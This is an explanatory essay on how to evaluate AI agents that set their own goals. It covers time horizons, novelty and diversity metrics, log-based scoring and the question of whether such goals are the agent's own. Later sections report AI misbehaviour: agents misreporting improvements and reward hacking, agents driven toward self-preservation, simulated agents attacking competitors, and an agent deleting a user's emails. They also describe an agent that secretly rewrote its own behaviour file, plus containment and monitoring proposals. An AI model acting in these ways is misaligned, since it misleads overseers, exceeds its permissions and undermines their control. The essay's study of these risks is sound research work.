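METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by choosing the tasks itself and timing people on them. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length $t$. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

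$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}.$$

The horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is one half. Suppose people need five seconds to pick up a block and an hour to build the bridge. A model that succeeds at 95% of the five-second tasks and 40% of the one-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 27 minutes. Neither invented agent's tasks alone would be enough to fit the curve, because each agent attempted tasks of only one length.

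METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

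The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

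These problems make the measure less precise, but it still works well for comparing models on the same tasks. It doesn't carry over to tasks that an agent invents, because nobody has timed people on them. Timing a few hundred invented tasks would be expensive, and for something like the constellations on Eko's island, it isn't clear when a person would have finished. A horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent can think of a worthwhile task, since METR comes up with the tasks.

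### Goals the agent didn't choose

The nearest substitute is to let the agent set its own tasks for a while and then test it on held-out goals, as Cloos and colleagues did on the island. Every agent faces the same test, so an agent gains nothing by choosing easy tasks for itself during practice.

The result then depends heavily on which goals the evaluators pick. An agent that has spent a week building towers will beat one that has spent it laying straight lines if the test is about towers, but lose if it is about lines. The evaluators could draw goals at random from a wide range, but somebody has to define the range, and the test won't measure skills outside it.

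An agent may also learn during the test. Cloos and colleagues suggest this as a reason experienced and new agents built single towers of similar height, since an hour may be long enough to learn the skill from scratch. A shorter test would show the effects of earlier learning more clearly, but it would also penalise agents that are merely slow.

### Counting different activities

Another approach is to look at what the agent did and measure its variety. The simplest way is to sort activities into categories and count the categories. This treats a single throw the same as a week of throwing, so ecologists and others often use an effective number of categories instead. If $p_i$ is the share of activities in category $i$, it is

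$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

An agent that divides its time equally between towers, lines, throws and climbs has $D = 4$. One that spends 97% of its time on towers and 1% on each of the others has $D = 1.2$.

Both counts depend on the categories used. Cloos and colleagues tracked how many different activity labels each island agent accumulated, and they note that a fixed list limits the diversity they can detect. Agent 12's butterfly, sailboat and clock count as one activity if all patterns on the ground share a label, but giving each figure its own label makes agent 12 one of the most varied agents on the island. The checklist of discoveries that Ye and colleagues used to score exploration has the same limit, because an agent that finds something unlisted gets no credit.

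Measures based on text similarity don't need a list, but they may count rewordings as new tasks. LMA3's 9,000 goals included many such duplicates. It is safer to measure variety with both coarse and fine categories, and to trust a ranking of agents only if it holds for both. Even then, an agent that moves blocks at random may score very well.

### New to whom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. This definition excludes the random agent. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's expected error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products.

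- **Novelty:** whatever the observer has seen so far, some later products are harder to predict. For every $t$ and $T > t$, there is a later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$.
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the history makes a given product easier to predict. For every $T$ and $t < T$, there is a $t'$ between them with $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$.

Here are invented errors for an observer who watches three agents build things out of blocks:

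| What the agent builds | Error on build 40 after seeing 10 | Error on build 80 after seeing 10 | Error on build 80 after seeing 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tower every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random heaps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Designs that reuse parts of earlier designs | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Only the last agent meets both conditions. The heaps are always surprising, but they don't become more surprising, and studying them doesn't help.

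The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft, which an engineering student can learn from but a mouse can't. This dependence is useful because it makes evaluators name the observer, but it also means that two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the same agent. Measuring the error also requires deciding which features of a product matter. If exact block positions count, for example, a tower built 1 cm to the left is a new product.

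The definition also describes an endless sequence, but every experiment ends. An agent could show rising novelty for thirty hours and then produce nothing new in hour 31. Like learning progress, the definition doesn't account for whether the products are worth having.

### Asking people what they think of the goals

Researchers usually use ratings to measure a task's value. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Guy Davidson, Graham Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated room with balls, blocks and furniture. The researchers wrote each game as a program that could score a player's actions, in a language based on PDDL.

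They then learned a *fitness function* that gave high scores to programs resembling the human games. A search algorithm divided the space of possible games into cells and used this function to find a good new game in each. People rated the human and generated games on qualities such as how fun and human-like they seemed.

Raters could not distinguish the generated games from human ones in cells that also contained a human game. Games with higher fitness scores also got higher ratings for fun and human-likeness. So a program can produce goals that people find as sensible as their own, at least when those goals are close to ones people have already produced. This test would be of little use for judging an agent valued for going beyond human examples, because raters might find its best goals strange. Raters also read descriptions of the games instead of playing them.

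In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), tested whether the ideas worked in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a person or from the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

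Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because the number of projects was small, the human lead is less certain than the larger drop in the model's scores. That drop is still enough to show that ratings of a proposal partly measure how well it reads.

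METR has tried something similar with newer models. It asked them to design AI evaluations, which is close to setting tasks for other agents, and its own researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", which was apparently a lower standard than usefulness. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar".

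### Reading the record of the work

Carrying out every idea with human experts is too slow for most purposes. Agents, however, leave something that human researchers seldom do, a log of every command they ran and every result they read. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, use this log to judge how an agent handles evidence, without knowing the right answer or the final score. Their method has four steps:

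1. A program divides the log into actions, results and the agent's own notes. It also records the rules of the task in a separate file.
2. A language model reads five steps at a time and writes short cards. Some cards describe actions, such as checking an expectation. Others describe statements, such as a belief or a prediction. Every card has to quote the log, and a program discards any card whose quotation doesn't match exactly.
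3. The same model answers narrow questions about the cards, such as whether a particular check tests a particular prediction. It votes three times, and the majority decides.
4. A program links statements to the actions that tested them and counts the links.

The agent gets no credit for a statement unless it also ran something that bears on it. Most of the scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took:

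| Score | Typical opportunity | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent states a belief | A result already in the log settles it |
| Experiment | The agent launches an experiment | It reads the result, reaches a verdict and doesn't later withdraw it |
| Revision | Evidence contradicts one of its ideas | It repairs the idea or states why it failed |

In one run, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed the status of a claim it had made, and 30 of its 62 experiments produced a lasting verdict. The average of these two shares, 0.52, is its experiment score. A share doesn't count if it is based on fewer than five checks or experiments.

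The fourth score penalizes *reward hacking*, which means manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the task. An agent with $k$ instances scores $1/(1+k)$, so a single instance halves the score. If $k$ were divided by the length of the run, one hack among thousands of honest steps would barely lower the score.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs. In 91 of them, agents had ten hours to train a small language model for a given test. In the other 28, agents tried to improve a chip design or break a record for training speed. People had set all these tasks, but the agents chose their own experiments.

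### Improvements that weren't there

For the chip designs and the speed record, the benchmarks had logged the real result of each experiment, so Shi and colleagues could compare it with the agent's verdict. The table gives the share of experiments that actually beat the best result so far in the run:

| The agent's verdict | Speed record (310 experiments) | Chip design (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
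| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 31% |

On the speed record, the agents' verdicts were far too optimistic but still informative, since experiments they called improvements were much more likely to be improvements than those they said were not. On the chip designs, the verdicts were nearly worthless, since an experiment the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it didn't comment on.

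Beating the best result so far is a strict standard. Some agents may have meant only that a result was better than the previous one, in which case they were less wrong than they appear in the table. Either way, 60% of follow-up experiments on the speed record built on an improvement that had not happened. Random variation was the main cause of these errors, because running the same program twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. An agent that chooses its next task based on such judgments is partly responding to noise, much like the robot hand that kept rolling the block.

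In the logs, a run's outcome correlated with the number of new ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run (0.53), but had almost no relation to the number of steps. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more of these late ideas than the worst. When one model attempted the same task twice, however, the better run had more late ideas in only 11 of 16 pairs, which would happen by luck about one time in ten. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between models.

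### How far to trust the log scores

The reward-hacking score has the best outside support. One benchmark's auditors had found cheating in 11 runs, and the score flagged 10 of them. The log of the run it missed didn't include the script that prepared the training data. The score also flagged 13 runs in which the auditors had not found cheating. These aren't necessarily false alarms, because the method also counts practices such as rerunning a program with different random seeds and reporting the best result as reward hacking.

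The other scores depend on what the agent writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for its experiments and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. But some models' logs don't include their reasoning, and a check earns no credit unless it bears on something in the log. Shi and colleagues can't tell whether missing reasoning was left out of the log or never happened, so a low score may reflect the company's logging policy more than the agent's work.

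If these scores were used for an agent that also sets its own tasks, the problem of the two invented agents would return. Each score is a share of opportunities that the agent itself creates. An agent that tests only whether blocks fall when it drops them can state its beliefs, test them all and score close to 1. The method can show that an agent's claims about its tasks are sound, which is useful, but it can't show whether the tasks were worth doing.

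### Acting on a given set of values

An evaluator who knows which values an agent is meant to follow can check whether its choices fit them. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in ValuePlanner, an agent that operates in a simulated home without an assigned task. The agent has seven values, including achievement, pleasure and care for its surroundings. A language model proposes subgoals that serve these values, and a classical planner works out the actions.

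Each agent has a weight $w_i$ for every value. If an action at time $t$ increases value $i$ by $\Delta V_{t,i}$, the total for the run is

$$\Delta V = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\, \Delta V_{t,i}.$$

Suppose tidying adds 3 to care for the surroundings and playing a computer game adds 4 to pleasure. An agent that weights care at 0.7 and pleasure at 0.3 gains 2.1 from tidying and 1.2 from the game, so tidying is the better choice. The game is the better choice if the weights are reversed.

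Zhang and colleagues combine this total with two other measures. For *preference alignment*, they use a language model to infer the agent's ranking of the seven values from its actions alone. The score is 1 if the inferred ranking matches the true one and −1 if it is exactly reversed, with more weight on the top of the ranking. *Action diversity* is the number of different types of action the agent takes, which helps to detect an agent that repeats one rewarding action. The researchers compared ValuePlanner with four other agents, including ReAct, which decides one step at a time, and D2A, which acts on desires. Each had the same description of the values.

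| Agent | Total value gained | Preference alignment | Types of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained more value and did a wider range of things, but its values were no easier to infer from its behaviour than ReAct's. Its advantage seems to be that it gets more done. Part of its lead in value may also arise because a language model inside ValuePlanner critiques each plan on how well it maximises total value, and another language model later calculates that total.

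Human judgements give the measures some support. Thirteen people compared pairs of runs, and their preferences agreed closely with the model's scores. Other participants inferred ValuePlanner's ranking from its behaviour much better than chance. However, a simplified version that never revised its plan gained slightly more value (18.3) than the full version. Zhang and colleagues defend revision, arguing that it makes behaviour more coherent, a quality their total doesn't measure.

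These measures suit a household robot whose owner has chosen its values. They assess only how faithfully an agent pursues its values, so an agent that valued only something trivial, such as alphabetical order, could still score perfectly.

### Comparing agents that chose different tasks

The two invented agents can't be compared on their own tasks, but they can swap. POET already does this in training when it tries its walkers on one another's obstacle courses. Suppose the results are as follows:

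| | The first agent's 100 trivial tasks | The second agent's 20 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 95 | 0 |
| Second agent | 90 | 8 |

The swap shows that the second agent can do most of what the first can, and some things the first can't, so the two aren't copies of one program.

Pooling the tasks would be a mistake because an agent could take the lead by writing more easy tasks. The second agent leads by 82% to 79% on the 120 pooled tasks. If the first agent had written 1,000 trivial tasks, and success rates on each author's tasks had stayed the same, the first agent would lead by 93% to 89%. Giving each task author equal weight prevents this. The first agent then averages 47.5% and the second 65%, however many tasks either writes.

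Swapping tasks works only if someone has checked the tasks and their tests, since an agent could otherwise write tasks that only it can pass. Agents may also unintentionally write tasks that suit their own strengths. Adding held-out goals from a third party reduces both problems. With enough shared tasks, evaluators can estimate each task's difficulty from the results of many agents, as Fithian does for METR's tasks. This would place invented tasks on a common scale without timing people on them.

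### Judges that share the agent's tastes

A language model that judges whether a task is interesting probably learned what counts as interesting from much the same text as the model that proposed the task. In OMNI-EPIC, agreement between the two was part of the evidence for the system's success. Hiding the agent's identity helps a little, though a judge may still prefer a familiar style. When Cloos and colleagues had a language model score three Claude models for play, they removed the models' names from the records.

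A better test is to change the judge and see which scores stay the same. Shi and colleagues had a second model score a dozen of the chip-design records. The reward-hacking scores didn't change. The evidence scores differed by 0.16 on average, about as much as agents' evidence scores differed from each other in another of the benchmarks. Comparing agents on evidence therefore makes little sense unless the same judge scored them, and even then the ranking may depend on the judge.

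The contrast probably arises because a reward-hacking question refers to a written rule, such as a ban on training with test items, which leaves less room for taste. People remain the best check on questions of taste, despite their cost. METR's recent tests included scoring philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people, according to Newsroom America. But human raters also have shared tastes, so for goals that people are meant to find useful, the strongest evidence comes from carrying them out, as Si and colleagues did.

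### Credit for choosing well

A good result may come from an excellent choice of task, or from skilful work on a mediocre one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, try to separate these for agents that do research on AI systems. They tested seven models on 36 given tasks, such as speeding up a program, and scored three parts of the process using only recorded test results:

- **Choice of direction:** how high the agent's best result has climbed early, midway and late in the run.
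- **Execution:** how often its changes run and give correct output, with a deduction for failed builds.
- **Use of feedback:** how much of its best result it keeps, and how well it recovers when a change makes things worse.

| Model | Final score | Choice of direction | Execution | Use of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 |

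The two models finish with almost the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 is better at making its changes work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at keeping its gains. Someone trying to improve either model would learn little from the final scores alone.

The score for direction also depends on execution. It rises only when a change works, so an agent that has a good idea but introduces a bug scores low on both direction and execution. The score also rewards safe choices. Li and colleagues had language models review the best solution from each model on each task, and only 3 of the 252 counted as novel approaches, although most of the agents executed their ideas reliably.

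Random assignment separates choice from execution more cleanly. In the study by Si and colleagues, researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas that they had not written, so differences between the two groups of papers were unlikely to come from one group having better researchers.

The same design would work for an agent that sets itself practice tasks. Evaluators could make two identical copies of a third agent. One copy would practise the first hypothetical agent's trivial tasks and the other the second agent's hard ones, with the same number of attempts, and both would then be tested on the same held-out goals. If one copy's success rate rose from 20% to 21% and the other's from 20% to 35%, the difference would come from the choice of tasks, since nothing else differed. A much weaker learner might gain more from the trivial tasks, so the evaluators would need to repeat the test with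 learners of different abilities before calling either agent the better task setter.

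## In what sense the goals are the agent's own

A system may set tasks better than another and still work entirely for somebody else, much as a good teacher can follow a syllabus that a ministry wrote. People who disagree about whether an agent's goals are its own are often answering different questions: who wrote the particular goal, who set the standard by which the system chooses between goals, and whether anything matters to the system itself, so that things can go well or badly for it.

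The answers can come apart, as three systems from the chronology show:

| System | Who wrote the goal | Who fixed the standard | Does anything matter to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS (1971) | A person | A person, since STRIPS doesn't choose between goals | Nothing suggests it |
| Voyager (2023) | GPT-4 | Mostly the researchers, who asked for diverse discoveries that weren't too hard | Nothing suggests it; its health is a number in a prompt |
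| Eko (2026) | The model | Nobody wrote one down, but the model's training and files influenced its choices | Unknown; the island reset every hour whatever Eko did |

Eko's standard is the hardest to classify, because nobody decided that bowling or constellations were worth spending an hour on. Much of the disagreement is about whether training a model counts as setting its standard or only as causing it.

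A system can also be good at measuring its success by a standard it had no part in setting. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) compares how several kinds of AI measure success. A classical planner checks whether fixed conditions are met. A control system can continuously measure its distance from a target. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by its consequences. In all three cases, people supply the conditions, target or reward. Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic motivation reduces this dependence, but that no AI system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation.

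They also think that language models can't evaluate their own output without an outside signal. This seems too strong for agents like the one on the island that cancelled its own juggling record. It needed evidence from the world to do that, as a person would.

### Choosing within limits

*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines weak autonomy as choosing actions under goals that come from outside, and strong autonomy as setting one's own goals and values. An agent that writes its own goals meets only half of the definition of strong autonomy if somebody else supplied the values behind them.

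Nachkov and colleagues set a weaker standard. They accept that an agent's design and prompt always constrain its goals, but look for agents whose behaviour still *appears* unbounded. Someone who doubts that an agent's goals are its own could accept this standard, because it concerns only how the agent looks from outside.

Martela (2025) asks whether agents like Voyager have free will in a functional sense. The test is whether, to understand and predict a system, we need to treat it as having intentions, real alternatives and control over its actions. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends a similar test, which doesn't require the system to be unpredictable.

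According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela found that Voyager and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik both met all three conditions for free will. But somebody presumably assigns the drone its targets, so if it meets the conditions, they can't distinguish an agent's own goals from assigned ones.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals, wherever those goals came from. This gives odd results as a test of whether the goals are the agent's own. Shakey would have become autonomous if its owners had given up all authority over it while it was fetching a box, even though they had typed in the goal. Eko would not be autonomous as long as the researchers kept the authority to redirect it, however many games it invented. The definition is more useful for working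 out who is responsible for an agent.

### Shea's argument and the case of the sheepdog

The philosopher Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he argues that these purposes are externally imposed, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. In his view, an AI system wouldn't need to be made of living tissue to have its own purposes, but pursuing goals that conflict with its makers' wishes isn't enough. He bases the distinction on how purposes arise in nature, "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and thinks AI systems could move in that direction.

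*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) explains how a disobedient machine could still be serving an imposed purpose. Once somebody gives an artefact an end, certain means become necessary. For example, a robot that has to patrol a building for a year needs electricity, even if nobody mentioned charging. If it fights off a person who tries to unplug it, its maker may be horrified, but the robot needs the electricity only because of the patrol.

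Shea's argument depends on the step from "people imposed its purposes" to "it has no purposes of its own", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first alone. People bred sheepdogs for a job, yet a sheepdog also eats because it is hungry, so an animal can have both an imposed purpose and one of its own. Shea therefore also has to show that current AI lacks whatever gives the sheepdog its own purposes.

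An outside cause can't disqualify an AI's goals from being its own, because human goals have outside causes too. *Machine Intentions* describes a sceptic who asks how an artefact could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose. But Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, points out that human bodies also come from a design process, which in the first instance tracks the "interests" of genes. If such an origin made a purpose somebody else's, a parent's wish to protect a child would belong to the parent's genes.

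One possible answer is that a programmer, unlike natural selection, has a plan. This distinguishes people from STRIPS but works less well for trained models. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* describes the classical theory that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour that nobody planned. People choose the reward, but breeders also chose which sheepdogs to breed.

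Need is a better candidate. A sheepdog has to eat to stay alive, and it has to be alive to look for food. If Shea's "synergy" refers to this kind of loop, his conclusion about current AI is plausible, because most AI systems don't have to do anything to continue existing. But the loop wouldn't settle whether anything matters to a system the way pain matters to a person. Bacteria also have to feed themselves, and few people think going without food matters to them in that way.

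### Six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI agents such a need. In their view, an autonomous agent's norms come from the conditions for its own persistence, so what helps it continue is good for it and what threatens it is bad. They put six language-model agents on the internet with memory, tools and no assigned task. Every model call used up part of a budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

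The first agent nearly used up its budget because a program woke it every five minutes, and it spent most of the day's money reading its diary and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote the file describing its identity around a greeting to the next self who would wake up.

Over about twelve weeks, the agents also changed how they tried to survive. When posting in bulk attracted little attention, they turned to writing that only they could produce. They designed a system in which agents vouch for each other's continuity by signing records of one another's memories. They also did things unrelated to survival, and one agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

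No agent earned enough to pay for its own operation. The researchers first provided a fixed balance of $600, then switched on 9 May to a basic income of $15 a day. In June, a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5, the first money an agent had earned outside a task from the researchers.

So the agents' activity never sustained them the way eating sustains an animal. The costs were real, but Masumori and colleagues had decided that an agent would die when its account was empty, and they supplied the money when the agents couldn't earn it. They found that a model that competently solves an assigned problem is much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. They don't claim to have created artificial life.

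It is also unclear how much of the agents' behaviour came from the budget. The software underneath OpenLife included an instruction that the agent had "no independent goals" and must not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed this instruction and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Afterwards, the agents sent many more messages when no one had written to them in the previous 15 minutes.

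Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate emergent behaviour from the effect of the new description. To do so, they would need some agents with the description but no budget, and others with the budget but the old instruction.

### When self-direction conflicts with instructions

An instruction against self-preservation is useful because an agent that tries to keep itself running may put that ahead of its work. Masumori and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes did this, and even attacked competitors. An agent without a survival drive can also put other goals ahead of its assigned work. Nachkov and colleagues' agent, for example, may replace a user's task because its instructions allow it to.

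Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace the problem to differences between what designers want, what their system rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. They illustrate this with evolution, treating it as if its aim had been to produce beneficial intelligence. The learning agent here is an invented comparison:

| | Evolution of people | Agent that practises its own tasks |
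|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Beneficial intelligence | Useful skills |
| What the process rewards | Surviving and reproducing | Learning progress |
| What the agent pursues | Food, sex and much else | Perhaps new objects, because they often led to progress |

Ecoffet and colleagues think these differences turned out to be valuable in humans. People can ask where their desires came from, and they can use birth control or devote themselves to art. An AI agent that could question its incentives would have a stronger claim to having its own standard for choosing goals, but its designers could no longer rely on those incentives to control it.

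Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that testing such an agent once isn't enough. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a product $A$, and let $\epsilon$ be the most that is acceptable. A safety certificate based on an earlier product fails if, for some $t < t' < t^*$,

$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

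They connect this risk to the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, which requires that some later products always be harder to predict. However, a less predictable product isn't necessarily more harmful, since an agent could keep inventing surprising tunes forever. The definition gives a reason to keep checking, but it doesn't imply that something dangerous will eventually appear.

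Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents with OpenClaw, the software OpenLife runs on. In one, an agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. That agent was still pursuing its assigned task, so the incident is better evidence of unreliable memory than of self-chosen goals.

In the other, more relevant incident, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the resulting change for two weeks. The agent was altering the standard for its own later choices. OpenLife's agents are meant to edit such files.

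### Contained worlds, user feedback and other limits

The simplest precaution is to let the agent set its goals somewhere it can't do much harm. Cloos and colleagues' agents had no access to the internet, the simulator's code or other runs. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2024 that the leading open-ended systems still operated in narrow simulated worlds, and warned that the dangers would grow as agents moved into broader ones. Good behaviour in a restricted setting is weak evidence of how an agent would behave elsewhere. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one that stands in for the real world.

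OpenLife is less contained, but people monitor its agents, limit their resources and can halt any agent. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking the sender. Masumori and colleagues had not seen the agents try to escape containment or seize resources. They say this does not guarantee safety, and observations of only six closely monitored agents could hardly do so.

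User feedback on goals has even less support. In Nachkov and colleagues' study, feedback changed the agent's next task, but the effect soon wore off. A program could save the feedback automatically, but the researchers didn't test whether the agent would then keep following it. Ecoffet and colleagues cite experiments in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, and propose testing whether such choices also make the search safer. Since people can't review everything, Sheth and colleagues suggest lightweight automatic monitors that pass worrying cases to more capable supervisors.

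Another proposal is to keep exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, but the agent will probably discover less. To measure how much less, Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which a robot must find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that makes it hit a wall.

They also suggest copying a system partway through a run and letting the copies continue with different random choices, to see how far they diverge. The thirteen island agents are a rough version of this test, although they were copies from the start. Judging by how their runs differed, an observer could probably have predicted the kinds of things they would do, but not what a particular agent would do.

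Evidence from nature is mixed. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred friendly dogs from wolves, but also released cane toads in Australia, which damaged the environment without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, and Sheth and colleagues describe their own proposals as research directions rather than complete solutions.

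Shea sees another option in continuing to develop AI as an increasingly powerful tool without giving it purposes of its own. Masumori and colleagues are more hopeful about self-directed agents, and suggest that an agent's dependence on people for money, platforms and recognition could help keep its behaviour compatible with human interests. But dependence on people for money restrains an agent only while it can't support itself, and OpenLife's budget was meant to make the agents try to support themselves.
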